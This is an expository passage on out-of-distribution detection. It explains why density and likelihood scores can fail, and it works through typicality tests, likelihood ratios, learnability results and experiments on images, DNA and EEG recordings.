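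The proof constructs a distribution of foreign inputs that the detector cannot distinguish from normal ones. Many different inputs usually share the same score, so we can start with the distribution of normal inputs and move probability among inputs with equal scores. This changes the distribution of the inputs but not the distribution of their scores. At every threshold, the detector then flags the same share of foreign inputs as of normal ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

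If a cheat replaces a fair die with one that always lands on 4, each roll still has probability 1/6 under the fair die, as any face would. A score based on that probability is the same for every roll of either die, so it cannot distinguish them.

For continuous data, Zhang and colleagues used a round two-dimensional bell curve, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. They built two foreign distributions from it:

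- In the first, they flipped the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates had opposite signs. All points then fall in two of the four quadrants.
- In the second, they moved every point onto the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the centre.

A scatter plot would show either change, but a density score cannot detect it from single points, because the distances, and therefore the densities, have the same distribution as before. A score based on the difference between the two coordinates would detect the second distribution, where that difference is always zero. But it would miss other changes, such as shifting every point along the diagonal, which leaves the differences unchanged.

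*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates the theorem for any statistic, provided that normal inputs with the same score can still differ. The theorem also applies to a final score that combines several measurements, because the combination is itself a statistic.

This worst-case result shows that a detector's success always depends on which foreign inputs it receives. It does not show that house numbers or new species are arranged to defeat a given detector, and many detectors work well on particular kinds of foreign input. Zhang (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Failures in Anomaly Detection*, lists the assumptions behind common scores. A density score suits foreign inputs with low density in the chosen coordinates, and a likelihood ratio suits those with a low normal density relative to a stated comparison distribution. Anyone who uses another score has to justify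 its definition of "anomalous".

### Errors that no detector can avoid

Even when both distributions are fully known, any rule will sometimes be wrong if they overlap, because an input from a region where both densities are positive could have come from either source. For the two bell curves with equal numbers of normal and foreign inputs, the best rule flags everything above 1 and misclassifies 16% of each group. If only one input in a thousand is foreign, the rule with the fewest errors flags values above 4.45. It misses 99.3% of the foreign inputs and makes barely fewer errors than a rule that never flags anything. An operator who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm would choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

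Zhang and colleagues state this result slightly too broadly, because they require only that some foreign inputs fall within the support of the normal distribution. Their diagonal example meets that condition, yet checking whether a point's coordinates are equal separates the two sources perfectly, since a normal point lands on the diagonal with probability zero. The result holds when the two distributions share a region where both have positive density, as the two bell curves do.

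If the supports of the normal and foreign distributions don't overlap, the true normal density is zero at every foreign input and positive at every normal one, so a perfect density model would make no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for common image tests, since nobody would expect a source of animal and vehicle photographs to produce a house number. They acknowledge that it can't be tested.

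### Better models of normal data can detect worse

When the distributions overlap, a wrong model of p can detect foreign inputs better than the true one. Zhang and colleagues show this by constructing a model whose density is proportional to p(x)/q(x). This model describes normal data inaccurately, but it ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does, which is the best possible ranking. The true p ranks them differently unless p(x)/q(x) always increases with p(x).

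The two bell curves show how the error helps. Suppose an engineer models the normal data with a bell curve of standard deviation 1 but centres it at −1 instead of 0. The fit is worse, but the AUROC rises from 0.855 to 0.919, because the misplaced centre makes high values look more suspicious than low ones, and foreign inputs tend to be high. Li and colleagues point out that moving the centre further left keeps improving detection, towards a limit of 0.921, even as the model fits the data worse. The engineer could not choose this error deliberately without knowing that foreign inputs lie to the right, because the same error would make detection worse if they lay to the left.

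Zhang and colleagues also produced the effect with images. They needed a "true" distribution with a known density, so they used the output of an existing image generator, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, as the normal data. They then trained a second Glow model on 40,000 images from the first and stopped training early. The second model fitted the data worse, using 3.67 bits per dimension to encode the test images, compared with 3.45 for the true model. But with celebrity photographs as the foreign inputs, it reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true model, because its errors added more bits to the encoding of the faces than to the encoding of the normal images.

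Li and colleagues found the same conflict in models of real data. In one experiment, they used a trained classifier to extract features from the photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and modeled the features with one bell curve per class, as in the Mahalanobis method for classifiers. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores correlations and differences in spread. As they did this, the model fit normal images steadily worse but got steadily better at detecting images from other classes.

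In a second experiment, they trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on the celebrity photographs and used CIFAR-10 as the foreign data. Like Glow, these models compute a density for each image. The models with the poorest fit were also poor at detecting the foreign images. As fit improved, the AUROC rose up to a point and then fell.

The same problem appeared in a newer kind of generator, a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues scored each image by the model's training loss, which measures how well it removes added noise. The score worked fairly well on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist but failed badly on close-up textures. The model could often reconstruct a noisy texture accurately even though it had not trained on that texture collection. This result is evidence against that score, but it doesn't rule out other ways of using a diffusion model to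 detect foreign inputs.

A model that fits the data well can still fail to detect foreign inputs, even when no input could come from both the normal and foreign sources. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a million equally probable normal images and 10,000 foreign images that the true source never produces. If a model wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability evenly to the foreign images, each normal image has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each foreign image has 1 in a million, so the model ranks every foreign image as more normal than every genuine one.

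Yet the usual measure of fit, the average negative log probability of normal images, rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255. With 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the measure rises to 13.8156. A generator with this fault would produce normal images at least 99% of the time. Developers who checked only its samples and average fit could easily miss the fault.

This example supports the view of Zhang and colleagues that estimation error causes many failures on images. Others dispute that view by appealing to the typical set. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that such reversals are rare in tabular data. The image experiments are good evidence that a model can fit its training data well and still detect foreign inputs poorly, but not of how often this happens.

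### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh object to density scores even when the model is perfect. A change of coordinates lowers the density in regions it stretches and raises it in regions it compresses. If y = f(x) is a new way to record a single measurement x, the density at y equals p(x) divided by |f′(x)|, the local rate of stretching. With many measurements, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′(x).

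Suppose a workshop makes cubes with sides of up to 1 centimetre, and the probability density at side length x is 2x, so larger cubes are more common. One clerk records each cube's side length, another the area of one face (x²), and a third the volume (x³). The three records contain the same information, since each number determines the other two.

| Recorded quantity | Density of a cube with side 0.2 | Density of a cube with side 0.8 |
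|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Face area | 1 | 1 |
| Volume | 3.33 | 0.83 |

A density score would mark the small cube as more anomalous in the first record, neither cube in the second, and the large cube in the third, even though the cubes are the same in all three.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates can make every point equally dense or give the points almost any chosen ranking. When each point has two or more measurements, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that the data form a standard bell curve in the chosen coordinates is therefore not enough to determine which points are outliers.

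One constructed example uses coloured pixels, each described by three numbers. Most pixels are shades of black, a few are white, and even fewer are a particular dark grey. Black pixels are far more common than white ones, but they are spread over a region a thousand times larger, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of about 0.0001. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but a density score flags only the grey ones, which look almost black.

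The likelihood ratio does not have this problem. A change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor, which cancels. If foreign cubes have evenly spread sides, the ratio q/p is 2.5 for the small cube and 0.625 for the large one, whether the clerk records sides or volumes. We still have to choose the foreign distribution. Cubes with evenly spread sides do not have evenly spread volumes, so choosing either distribution is an assumption about the world rather than a neutral default.

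Zhang and colleagues replied that a change of coordinates cannot move a point into the support of the normal distribution. If all foreign inputs lie outside the support, their density remains zero and no change of coordinates can rank them above normal inputs. Le Lan and Dinh answered that even slight random noise in the pixels makes every image possible under both sources, and that in general nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the support. Both arguments are sound under their own assumptions, but the second is closer to how detectors work in practice, because most density models give some density to every possible image.

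Le Lan and Dinh argue that designers of detection methods must state their prior knowledge, either by justifying the coordinates or by naming a comparison distribution, but they do not conclude that detection is hopeless. Categorical data need the same care because their probabilities, though unaffected by coordinates, depend on how someone divides the data into categories.

Li and colleagues give an example with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the photographs are split equally between dogs and cats, each dog breed has a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. A model that distinguishes breeds therefore assigns every dog a probability 100 times lower than every cat. If the aim is to detect other species, the model should distinguish only dogs from cats, which are equally common. The right level of detail depends on what the user wants to count as foreign.

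### Likelihood ratios against a background model

Developers rarely have a sample of the foreign inputs their system will receive, but they can sometimes build a stand-in for q. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) did this for bacterial DNA. A classifier trained on known bacteria will also receive sequences from unknown ones, and it may confidently assign them to a known class. Ren and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each letter of a DNA sequence from the preceding letters, which gives a probability for the whole sequence. Using this probability to detect unknown classes gave an AUROC of only 0.626.

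They traced much of the problem to GC-content, the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and strongly affects the probability the model assigns. An unknown bacterium could therefore look normal because of its GC-content, even if it had none of the patterns that distinguish the known classes.

Their remedy treats each sequence as a mixture of background and meaningful patterns. If the two parts are independent, the probability of the sequence is the product of their probabilities. A second model, trained to capture only the background, supplies a comparison:

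score = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the model of normal sequences and p₀ is the background model. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels and leaves the contribution of the patterns. A low score suggests a foreign input. Suppose that one sequence has log probabilities of −100 under p and −130 under p₀, while another has −90 and −92. The second is more probable under p, but the first has the higher score, 30 compared with 2, because the normal model predicts it much better than the background model does.

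Ren and colleagues trained the background model on normal sequences with some letters, usually 10–20%, replaced at random. This breaks up the patterns while roughly preserving the overall composition. The cancellation is only approximate, because random replacement also pulls GC-content towards 50%. Replacing 20% of the letters, for example, raises a GC-content of 30% to about 35%.

The ratio outperformed the plain probability on images and had the best results of the methods compared on the DNA task. But the method used some knowledge of foreign inputs, because the team chose the replacement rate using bacterial classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, then tested the detector on classes discovered later. They also showed that simulated foreign data could be used to choose the rate. The theory guarantees the best ranking only for foreign inputs that resemble the corrupted sequences. A newly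 discovered bacterium is not a known one with random errors, so the evidence that the ratio works on real bacteria is experimental.

Other teams have used different stand-ins, including a general image compressor and a model trained on a broad collection of images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such ratios can also help by cancelling any estimation error that the normal and background models share on an unfamiliar image.

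The DNA task also shows why prior odds matter. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60–80% of bacterial sequences belong to unknown species. If a classifier received inputs in those proportions, the prior odds that an input is foreign would be between 1.5 and 4, compared with about 0.001 in the bell-curve example. A sequence equally typical of both sources would then be more likely to be foreign than normal.

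### When a detector can learn the difference

The results so far concern fixed scores and known distributions. Learning theory covers detectors that improve with more normal data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether a training method that sees only normal examples can approach the lowest achievable error for every pair of normal and foreign distributions in a given family. If the family contains every possible pair, no method can do this for any nontrivial detector.

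One obstacle is that the distributions of normal and foreign inputs can overlap, in which case no rule can detect every foreign input without raising false alarms. The best compromise depends on how common foreign inputs are. For the two bell curves, the best threshold was 1 when normal and foreign inputs were equally common, and 4.45 when one input in a thousand was foreign. Normal training data, in any quantity, contain no information about that proportion.

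The problem remains even when normal and foreign inputs have separate supports. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited flexibility, which include most neural networks of a fixed size. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) removed that restriction in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. A finite sample always leaves gaps that could contain foreign inputs or normal inputs not yet seen, so a detector risks errors whether it accepts or rejects inputs there. If half of all inputs are foreign, every training method has an expected error of at least 25% for some pair of distributions with separate supports.

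Detection becomes learnable when the designer can assume more. Garov and Chaudhuri establish the following results, where "yes" means the error eventually becomes as small as desired.

| Assumption | Learnable from normal data? |
|---|---|
| The supports do not overlap | No |
| A gap of known minimum width separates the supports | Yes |
| The supports do not overlap, and either density is smooth to a known degree | Yes |
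| The supports do not overlap, and the normal support is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Only with a single measurement |
| As in the previous row, and normal inputs also have a density | Yes |

The gap assumption is that no foreign input can lie within a distance τ of a normal one. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest, without ever accepting a foreign input. Its only errors are flagging rare normal inputs farther than τ from every training example, and these errors become less common as the sample grows.

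For a convex support, the detector accepts the smallest convex region that contains all the training examples. With a single continuous measurement, that region is the range from the smallest example to the largest. A new normal input falls outside it with probability 2/(n + 1) after n examples, or 0.2% after 999. With two measurements, most of the normal probability may lie on the boundary of a circle. The smallest convex region containing finitely many boundary points excludes almost all the others, so the fourth row requires a further assumption.

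For many of these families, no single sample size is enough for every distribution. Even when a detector is certain to succeed with enough examples, its designer may not be able to say in advance how many it needs. A known limit on the size of the normal support solves this problem under the gap and smoothness assumptions, but not under convexity. The designer must also know the width of the gap or the degree of smoothness beforehand, and cannot learn from normal data alone how close foreign inputs will come.

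Fang and colleagues identify another favourable case, in which the designer considers only a finite number of possible normal distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each of these distributions, a single rule performs close to the best achievable level both on inputs from that distribution and on inputs from every foreign distribution that might accompany it. They expect this condition to be realistic when foreign images differ clearly from the normal ones in both subject and style. They conclude that we should not expect one detection method to work everywhere.

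Unlabelled inputs collected after deployment add information, but they are not always enough to tell whether high-scoring inputs are foreign or rare but normal. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) compares two situations that produce identical streams. In one, every input is normal, but the normal distribution has drifted and high scores have become more common as a result. In the other, the normal distribution is unchanged, and foreign inputs have arrived with scores distributed exactly like the normal tail.

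In the second situation, suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs are foreign. The top 10% of the 950 normal inputs, or 95, score in the same range as the foreign ones, so that range holds 145 inputs. A detector that must keep its false-positive rate at 10% even if the first situation is the real one can flag only 100 of the 1,000. Since it cannot tell the 145 apart, it can expect to catch at most 100/145, or 69%, of the foreign inputs. More unlabelled data from the same stream would not raise that limit. The operator would need labels for some of the inputs, or a reason to rule out one of the two situations.

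## Density and typicality in high-dimensional data

Density scoring relies on out-of-distribution inputs falling where the density of normal data is low. But when each input has many measurements, out-of-distribution inputs can fall where the density is highest, even though normal inputs almost never fall there. This can happen, for example, with a Gaussian distribution over 1,000 independent measurements, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

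For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance of a draw from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared measurements, each equal to 1 on average. The squared distance is therefore about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, and the distance is about 31.6. More than 99% of draws lie in a thin shell between 29.5 and 33.5 from the centre. The log density at distance r is −r²/2 plus a constant, so it is about 500 natural-log units higher at the centre than at a typical draw. A density score would therefore rank an input at the centre as more normal than anything the distribution is likely to produce.

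Draws rarely land near the centre because there is so little volume there. At half the usual distance, 15.8, the density is e³⁷⁵ times higher, but a shell of the same relative thickness has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about e⁶⁹³) times less volume, so it contains far less probability.

Suppose a foreign source has the same centre as the normal data but 20% less variance in every measurement. Its inputs lie about 28.3 from the centre, and their log density under the distribution of the normal data is about 100 units higher than that of normal inputs. If we pick one input from each source, the foreign one has the higher density more than 99.9% of the time, so a score based on low density has an AUROC close to zero, even though the model of the normal data is exact. However, flagging every input closer than about 29.8 to the centre misclassifies less than 1% of each group.

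### Higher likelihoods for house numbers

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that density models can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind they were trained on, the opposite of what researchers widely expected. They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured how many bits it needed to encode each of the 3,072 numbers in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher density, which this literature calls likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.464 bits per number on average, while images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View, needed 2.389. The difference is about 3,300 bits over a whole image, so the density of a typical house-number image was higher by a factor of roughly 2³³⁰⁰.

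Two other kinds of density model gave the same result. A model trained on photographs of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothing. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models did not remove it. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. For the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per number.

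Glow belongs to a family of models called normalizing flows, which learn a reversible function f that turns an image x into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. The log density of the image is then

log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses space around x. House numbers had slightly lower values of the first term, as one would hope, but much higher values of the second. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a version of Glow in which the second term is the same for every image. House numbers still had the higher likelihood.

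For this restricted version, they derived an approximate explanation. If two sets of images have the same average image, the difference in their average log density is about

½ Tr[ C (Σ_foreign − Σ_normal) ]

where C is the curvature of the log density at the average image and each Σ is a covariance matrix. The log density falls away from the average image, so C is negative, and foreign images with less variance come out with a higher density. The two collections have similar averages, and the variance of house numbers is lower by 20%, 11% and 21% in the three colour channels. This is nearly the situation in the shell example. The explanation also predicts that making images greyer, which reduces their variance, should raise their likelihood, and it did. The approximation is crude, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge, and the derivation does not cover ordinary Glow models.

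### The typical set and a test based on it

The shell is an example of a typical set, an idea from Claude Shannon's theory of information. Let H be the entropy of a distribution, which is the average of −log p(x) over its own draws. For a small number ε, a sequence of N draws belongs to the typical set if

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) [log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_N)] ≤ H + ε

A sequence of N draws is typical when its average log density is close to the expected value, so an unusually high density excludes it, as does an unusually low one. When N is large enough, the set of typical sequences contains nearly all of the probability. A single input with many measurements can behave similarly. One draw from a 1,000-dimensional standard normal distribution is typical if ½ |1,000 − r²| ≤ ε, where r is its distance from the centre and ε is the chosen tolerance. With ε = 50, this condition accepts distances between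 30.0 and 33.2, which covers about 97.5% of draws and excludes the centre.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this definition into a test for any model that can compute a likelihood. It has three steps:

- Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training data. This detected foreign data markedly better than averaging over images generated by the model.
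- Compute the same average for the batch of M new inputs and take its absolute difference from H.
- Draw many batches of size M at random from held-out normal data, compute their differences from H, and use the 99th percentile as the threshold.

The test can be run on a single input, but larger batches make it much more sensitive because random variation averages out. Suppose the foreign source in the shell example has only 5% less variance than the normal one. Its average log density is then 25 units above the normal average, while single normal inputs vary with a standard deviation of 22. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test catches about 6% of single foreign inputs. In batches of 25, the standard deviation of the average falls to 4.5, and the test catches 99.9% of foreign batches. However, a batch test assumes that all its inputs come from one source, and a monitor that must accept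 or reject each input individually cannot rely on that assumption.

### Successes and failures of the test

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of normal batches. With Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged 78% of pairs of house numbers but only 2% of pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs and 74% of batches of 25 such photographs. When a model trained on CIFAR-10 was given CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each.

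The test's results depended as much on the density model as on the data. In one comparison, the models were trained on photographs of clothing and the test had to detect images of letters in unusual fonts. With a variational autoencoder, which models images through a compressed code, the test flagged 99% of pairs of letter images. With PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, it flagged 1% of batches at every size tested, no more than expected by chance, because the letters and the clothing had almost the same distribution of likelihoods. The same thing happened when Glow was trained on the celebrity photographs of CelebA and given CIFAR images. In such cases, no test based on likelihood alone can separate the sources, whatever the batch size.

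Nalisnick and colleagues also used the shell directly as a test, converting each image to noise and checking its distance from the centre. For the CIFAR-10 model, this flagged only 9% of pairs of house-number images and 35% of batches of 25. Most house-number images were evidently not far from the shell, so the shell in noise space cannot be the main reason for their high likelihood.

Later papers report results for single images. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) and *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compare the typicality test with their own detectors. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reproduces figures from earlier work. The table gives the test's AUROC in each paper.

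| Normal data | Foreign data | Bomatter and colleagues | Javid and colleagues | Barkley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

In experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, the test did much better on CIFAR-10 and house numbers than plain likelihood, which had an AUROC of 0.105. But the test did worse than chance on celebrity faces. CIFAR-10 photographs have a wide range of likelihoods, and the faces' likelihoods are concentrated near the middle of that range, so most faces look more typical than many CIFAR-10 photographs.

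The large differences between the papers may come from the density models or from how each team prepared the images. Celebrity photographs are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so one set has to be resized. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images blurs them, and Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector that was apparently recognising this blur. Its AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 when they shrank the photographs.

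### The dispute over the cause

The typical-set explanation of the house-number result rests on three premises:

1. House numbers really do have a high density under the distribution behind CIFAR-10.
2. They occupy regions with almost no total probability.
3. A detector should therefore flag whatever lies outside the typical set.

Its supporters point out that models trained on CIFAR-10 never seem to generate house numbers, despite giving them high likelihoods. This is good evidence that the second premise is true of the models, but it doesn't show whether the models estimate the density correctly. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the typical set of the model, and later authors extended the argument to the data.

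Zhang and colleagues reject the first premise because they think the supports do not overlap and the models are wrong. Their objection that overlapping supports would make perfect detection impossible is weak when there are many measurements. In the shell example, the two sources have identical supports, yet the best rule misclassifies less than 1% of inputs.

Zhang and colleagues make a stronger case for model error. Their example with a million normal images showed that a model can fit well and still rank foreign images too high if few such images are possible. They argue that relatively few smooth images are possible. In a single-colour image, the first pixel determines all the others, whereas a textured image can vary in far more ways. Because smooth images occupy a small volume, a model that misplaced even a tiny amount of probability there would give them a high density. House numbers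 are mostly smooth, and CIFAR-10 photographs often have texture.

They also trained a version of PixelCNN to give low density to foreign images and found that it modelled normal images as well as before. A model can therefore fit the normal data without giving house numbers a high density. Ordinary training finds one of many solutions that fit equally well, and that one happens to be bad for detecting foreign images. The experiment supports the diagnosis, but it needed samples of the foreign images, so it does not provide a remedy for unknown ones.

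Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general ways of turning images into noise, neither of which is specific to the training set. A flow trained on animals and vehicles can therefore encode an image of a house number efficiently, because neighbouring pixels have similar colours there too. Detection improved when they changed the architecture to favour the content of images. They concluded that the properties that help a flow generate realistic images can make it worse at detecting out-of-distribution ones.

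Zhang and colleagues challenge the third premise with the example of a biased coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads. The all-heads sequence is outside the typical set, although it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore cannot make it the right boundary.

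The coin example does not show that an observer should accept 100 heads as normal. The chance of that sequence is about 3 in 10 trillion. If one coin in a million has two heads, the odds after 100 heads are about three million to one that this is such a coin. The sequence is suspicious because a plausible alternative would easily produce it, and the calculation does not depend on whether the sequence is in the typical set. A typicality test works well when the likely sources of out-of-distribution inputs produce unusually high or low densities. Zhang and colleagues interpret its success on house numbers as a correction for a known error in the models.

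The shell example proves that an exact model can give foreign inputs higher densities than normal ones, so the typical-set explanation is possible in principle. For photographs, nobody knows the true density, and the evidence from training favours model error as the explanation. Better models have not removed the problem so far. Bomatter and colleagues obtained the AUROC of 0.105 in 2026 with a modern continuous flow, which is more flexible than Glow.

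### Densities of features instead of pixels

Density depends on the coordinates, so one response is to model the features that a trained network extracts from an image instead of its pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) did this with the features of an image classifier in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, using low density to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.93, so the reversal disappeared.

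The method performed poorly on a harder test, with 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data and similar-looking classes as the foreign data. Its AUROC was 0.52, compared with 0.84 for the best established detector. A single bell curve fitted to the same features reached 0.71, so good features are not enough if the density estimate is poor. Järve and colleagues suspect that their density model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes.

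Barkley and colleagues combined features from large pretrained networks with a newer form of typicality. It uses s(x), the gradient of the log density, which statisticians confusingly also call a score. The statistic is

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x)

where κ(x) measures how sharply the log density curves downwards around x. For the 1,000-dimensional bell curve, s(x) = −x and κ(x) = 1,000, so T is the squared distance divided by 1,000. It is 0 at the centre and close to 1 on the shell. Other distributions have other usual values, so the detector learns the range of T from normal data and flags values that are rare there, whether high or low. A small diffusion model, trained to remove noise from the features, supplies the gradient.

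With the largest version of DINOv3, an image network, this detector separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.548 for the older typicality test on pixels. But the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same features without class labels, reached 0.970. On two harder tests with ImageNet classes, the Mahalanobis distance led by 0.707 to 0.614 with the smallest version of DINOv3 and by 0.887 to 0.882 with the largest. The gap also narrowed with larger language models when film reviews were the normal data, from 0.939 against 0.764 with the smallest version of Qwen3 tested to 0.951 against 0.949 with the largest. On a test with user requests, the two detectors were nearly level at every size.

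These results suggest that the choice of features matters more than the choice between a density test and a typicality test. As the network improved, foreign images moved away from the centre of the normal data, where a one-sided distance can detect them. However, the pretraining data contained far more images than the normal data and may have included many like the foreign ones, so the pretrained networks' success is weaker evidence of what a detector can do with normal data alone.

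### Looking for patterns in the noise

An input can be at a typical distance from the centre and still look nothing like a random draw. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the point whose measurements all equal 1 is 31.6 from the centre, in the middle of the shell. Its density is typical, but a random draw would almost never have 1,000 equal values.

Bomatter and colleagues use this idea in a detector called Signal in the Noise. They run a flow backwards to turn an image into noise and treat the 3,072 resulting values as independent draws from a standard bell curve. The Anderson–Darling test checks whether the values follow that distribution, and a second statistic checks for repeating patterns across them. The detector ranks each result among those of held-out normal images and uses the higher rank as its score.

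Its AUROC was 0.946 for house numbers and 0.671 for celebrity faces with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. It did better than likelihood and the typicality test on every dataset pair except one, where all three methods exceeded 0.99. The two checks still reflect a choice about which foreign inputs matter, since a foreign source could produce noise that passes both.

### Reconstruction by diffusion models

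A diffusion model's reconstruction error, which measures how well it removes added noise, can be lower for foreign inputs than for normal ones, just as likelihood can be higher. Javid and colleagues show that the average error on foreign inputs minus that on normal inputs has two parts. The first reflects the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The second reflects how hard each kind of input is to recover from noise, and it is negative when foreign inputs are easier. If the second part is negative enough to outweigh the first, foreign inputs have the lower average error even with a perfect model.

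Suppose normal inputs are always −1 or +1 and foreign inputs are always 0. With enough noise, a normal input's original value can't be determined from its noisy version, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is close to 0. That prediction's squared error is about 1 for normal inputs and almost 0 for foreign ones.

*DUO* addresses the problem by also measuring how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. In the example, a small change to an input near 0 can push the model toward either of two answers. Across twelve pairs of image collections, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the next best method and 0.701 for the typicality test. However, its AUROC was only 0.544 when CIFAR-100 was the normal data and celebrity faces were out-of-distribution.

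Rankings of these detectors should be read with care. Javid and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.944 for the reconstruction method DDPM-OOD on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, while Barkley and colleagues list 0.390 for the same method and pair of datasets. This gap is larger than most of the differences between competing methods.

### A test on brain recordings

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested a flow on hospital recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG) rather than photographs. They trained it on two-second segments with 19 channels, then altered new recordings in ways that could happen by mistake in a hospital. Each altered segment has an unaltered original, so it is clear which inputs are out-of-distribution. The table gives AUROCs for some of the changes.

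| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out most activity above 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Measure voltages against a different electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.998 |
| Swap two channels | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.754 |
| Filter out most activity below 2 Hz | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.604 |

Removing fast activity makes a recording smoother, and the flow assigns it a higher likelihood than almost any genuine recording. Changing the reference electrode lowers the likelihood. The typicality test detects both changes, which is useful when the direction of the likelihood shift isn't known in advance. It performs close to chance on the two subtler changes, which barely affect the likelihood.

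### What happens to genuine tail events

Typicality tests flag rare normal inputs as well as out-of-distribution ones. In the shell example, a threshold at the 99th percentile flags draws with a squared distance below about 885 or above about 1,115. A low-density test with the same false-positive rate flags only those with a squared distance above about 1,107. About half of the typicality test's false alarms are therefore normal inputs with unusually high densities.

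In photographs, such inputs are often simple pictures. When Bomatter and colleagues scored CIFAR-10 photographs and images of house numbers together, the images that the typicality test ranked as most foreign were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. Their likelihoods were even higher than those of the house numbers. Signal in the Noise ranked some house numbers among its most foreign images, but it also flagged CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain areas, because the flow failed to turn those areas into random noise.

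High scores on unaltered brain recordings can still be useful. A classifier that labels EEGs as normal or abnormal was less accurate on the 1% of unaltered recordings with the highest Signal in the Noise scores. Bomatter and Gouk think these are probably rare but genuine recordings of a kind that seldom appeared in the classifier's training data. A doctor should check the classifier's answers on them, but discarding them as foreign would remove examples the classifier could learn from.

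## Heavy tails and extreme value models

Whether a score is surprisingly high depends on how often normal data produce scores that high. Far out in the tail there are few or no reference data, so a detector has to rely on an assumed shape for the distribution. If the real tail is heavier than the assumed one, the detector can mistake rare but normal inputs for out-of-distribution ones.

### When the assumed tail is too thin

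The most commonly assumed distribution is the Gaussian. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but its tails are much heavier. Far from its centre, doubling the distance makes a draw beyond that distance only about eight times less likely. The table gives the chance that a draw lies at least a given number of standard deviations from the mean, in either direction.

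| Distance from the mean | Gaussian | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 22 | 1 in 25 |
| 3 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 72 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 309 |
| 10 | 1 in 66 billion trillion | 1 in 2,400 |

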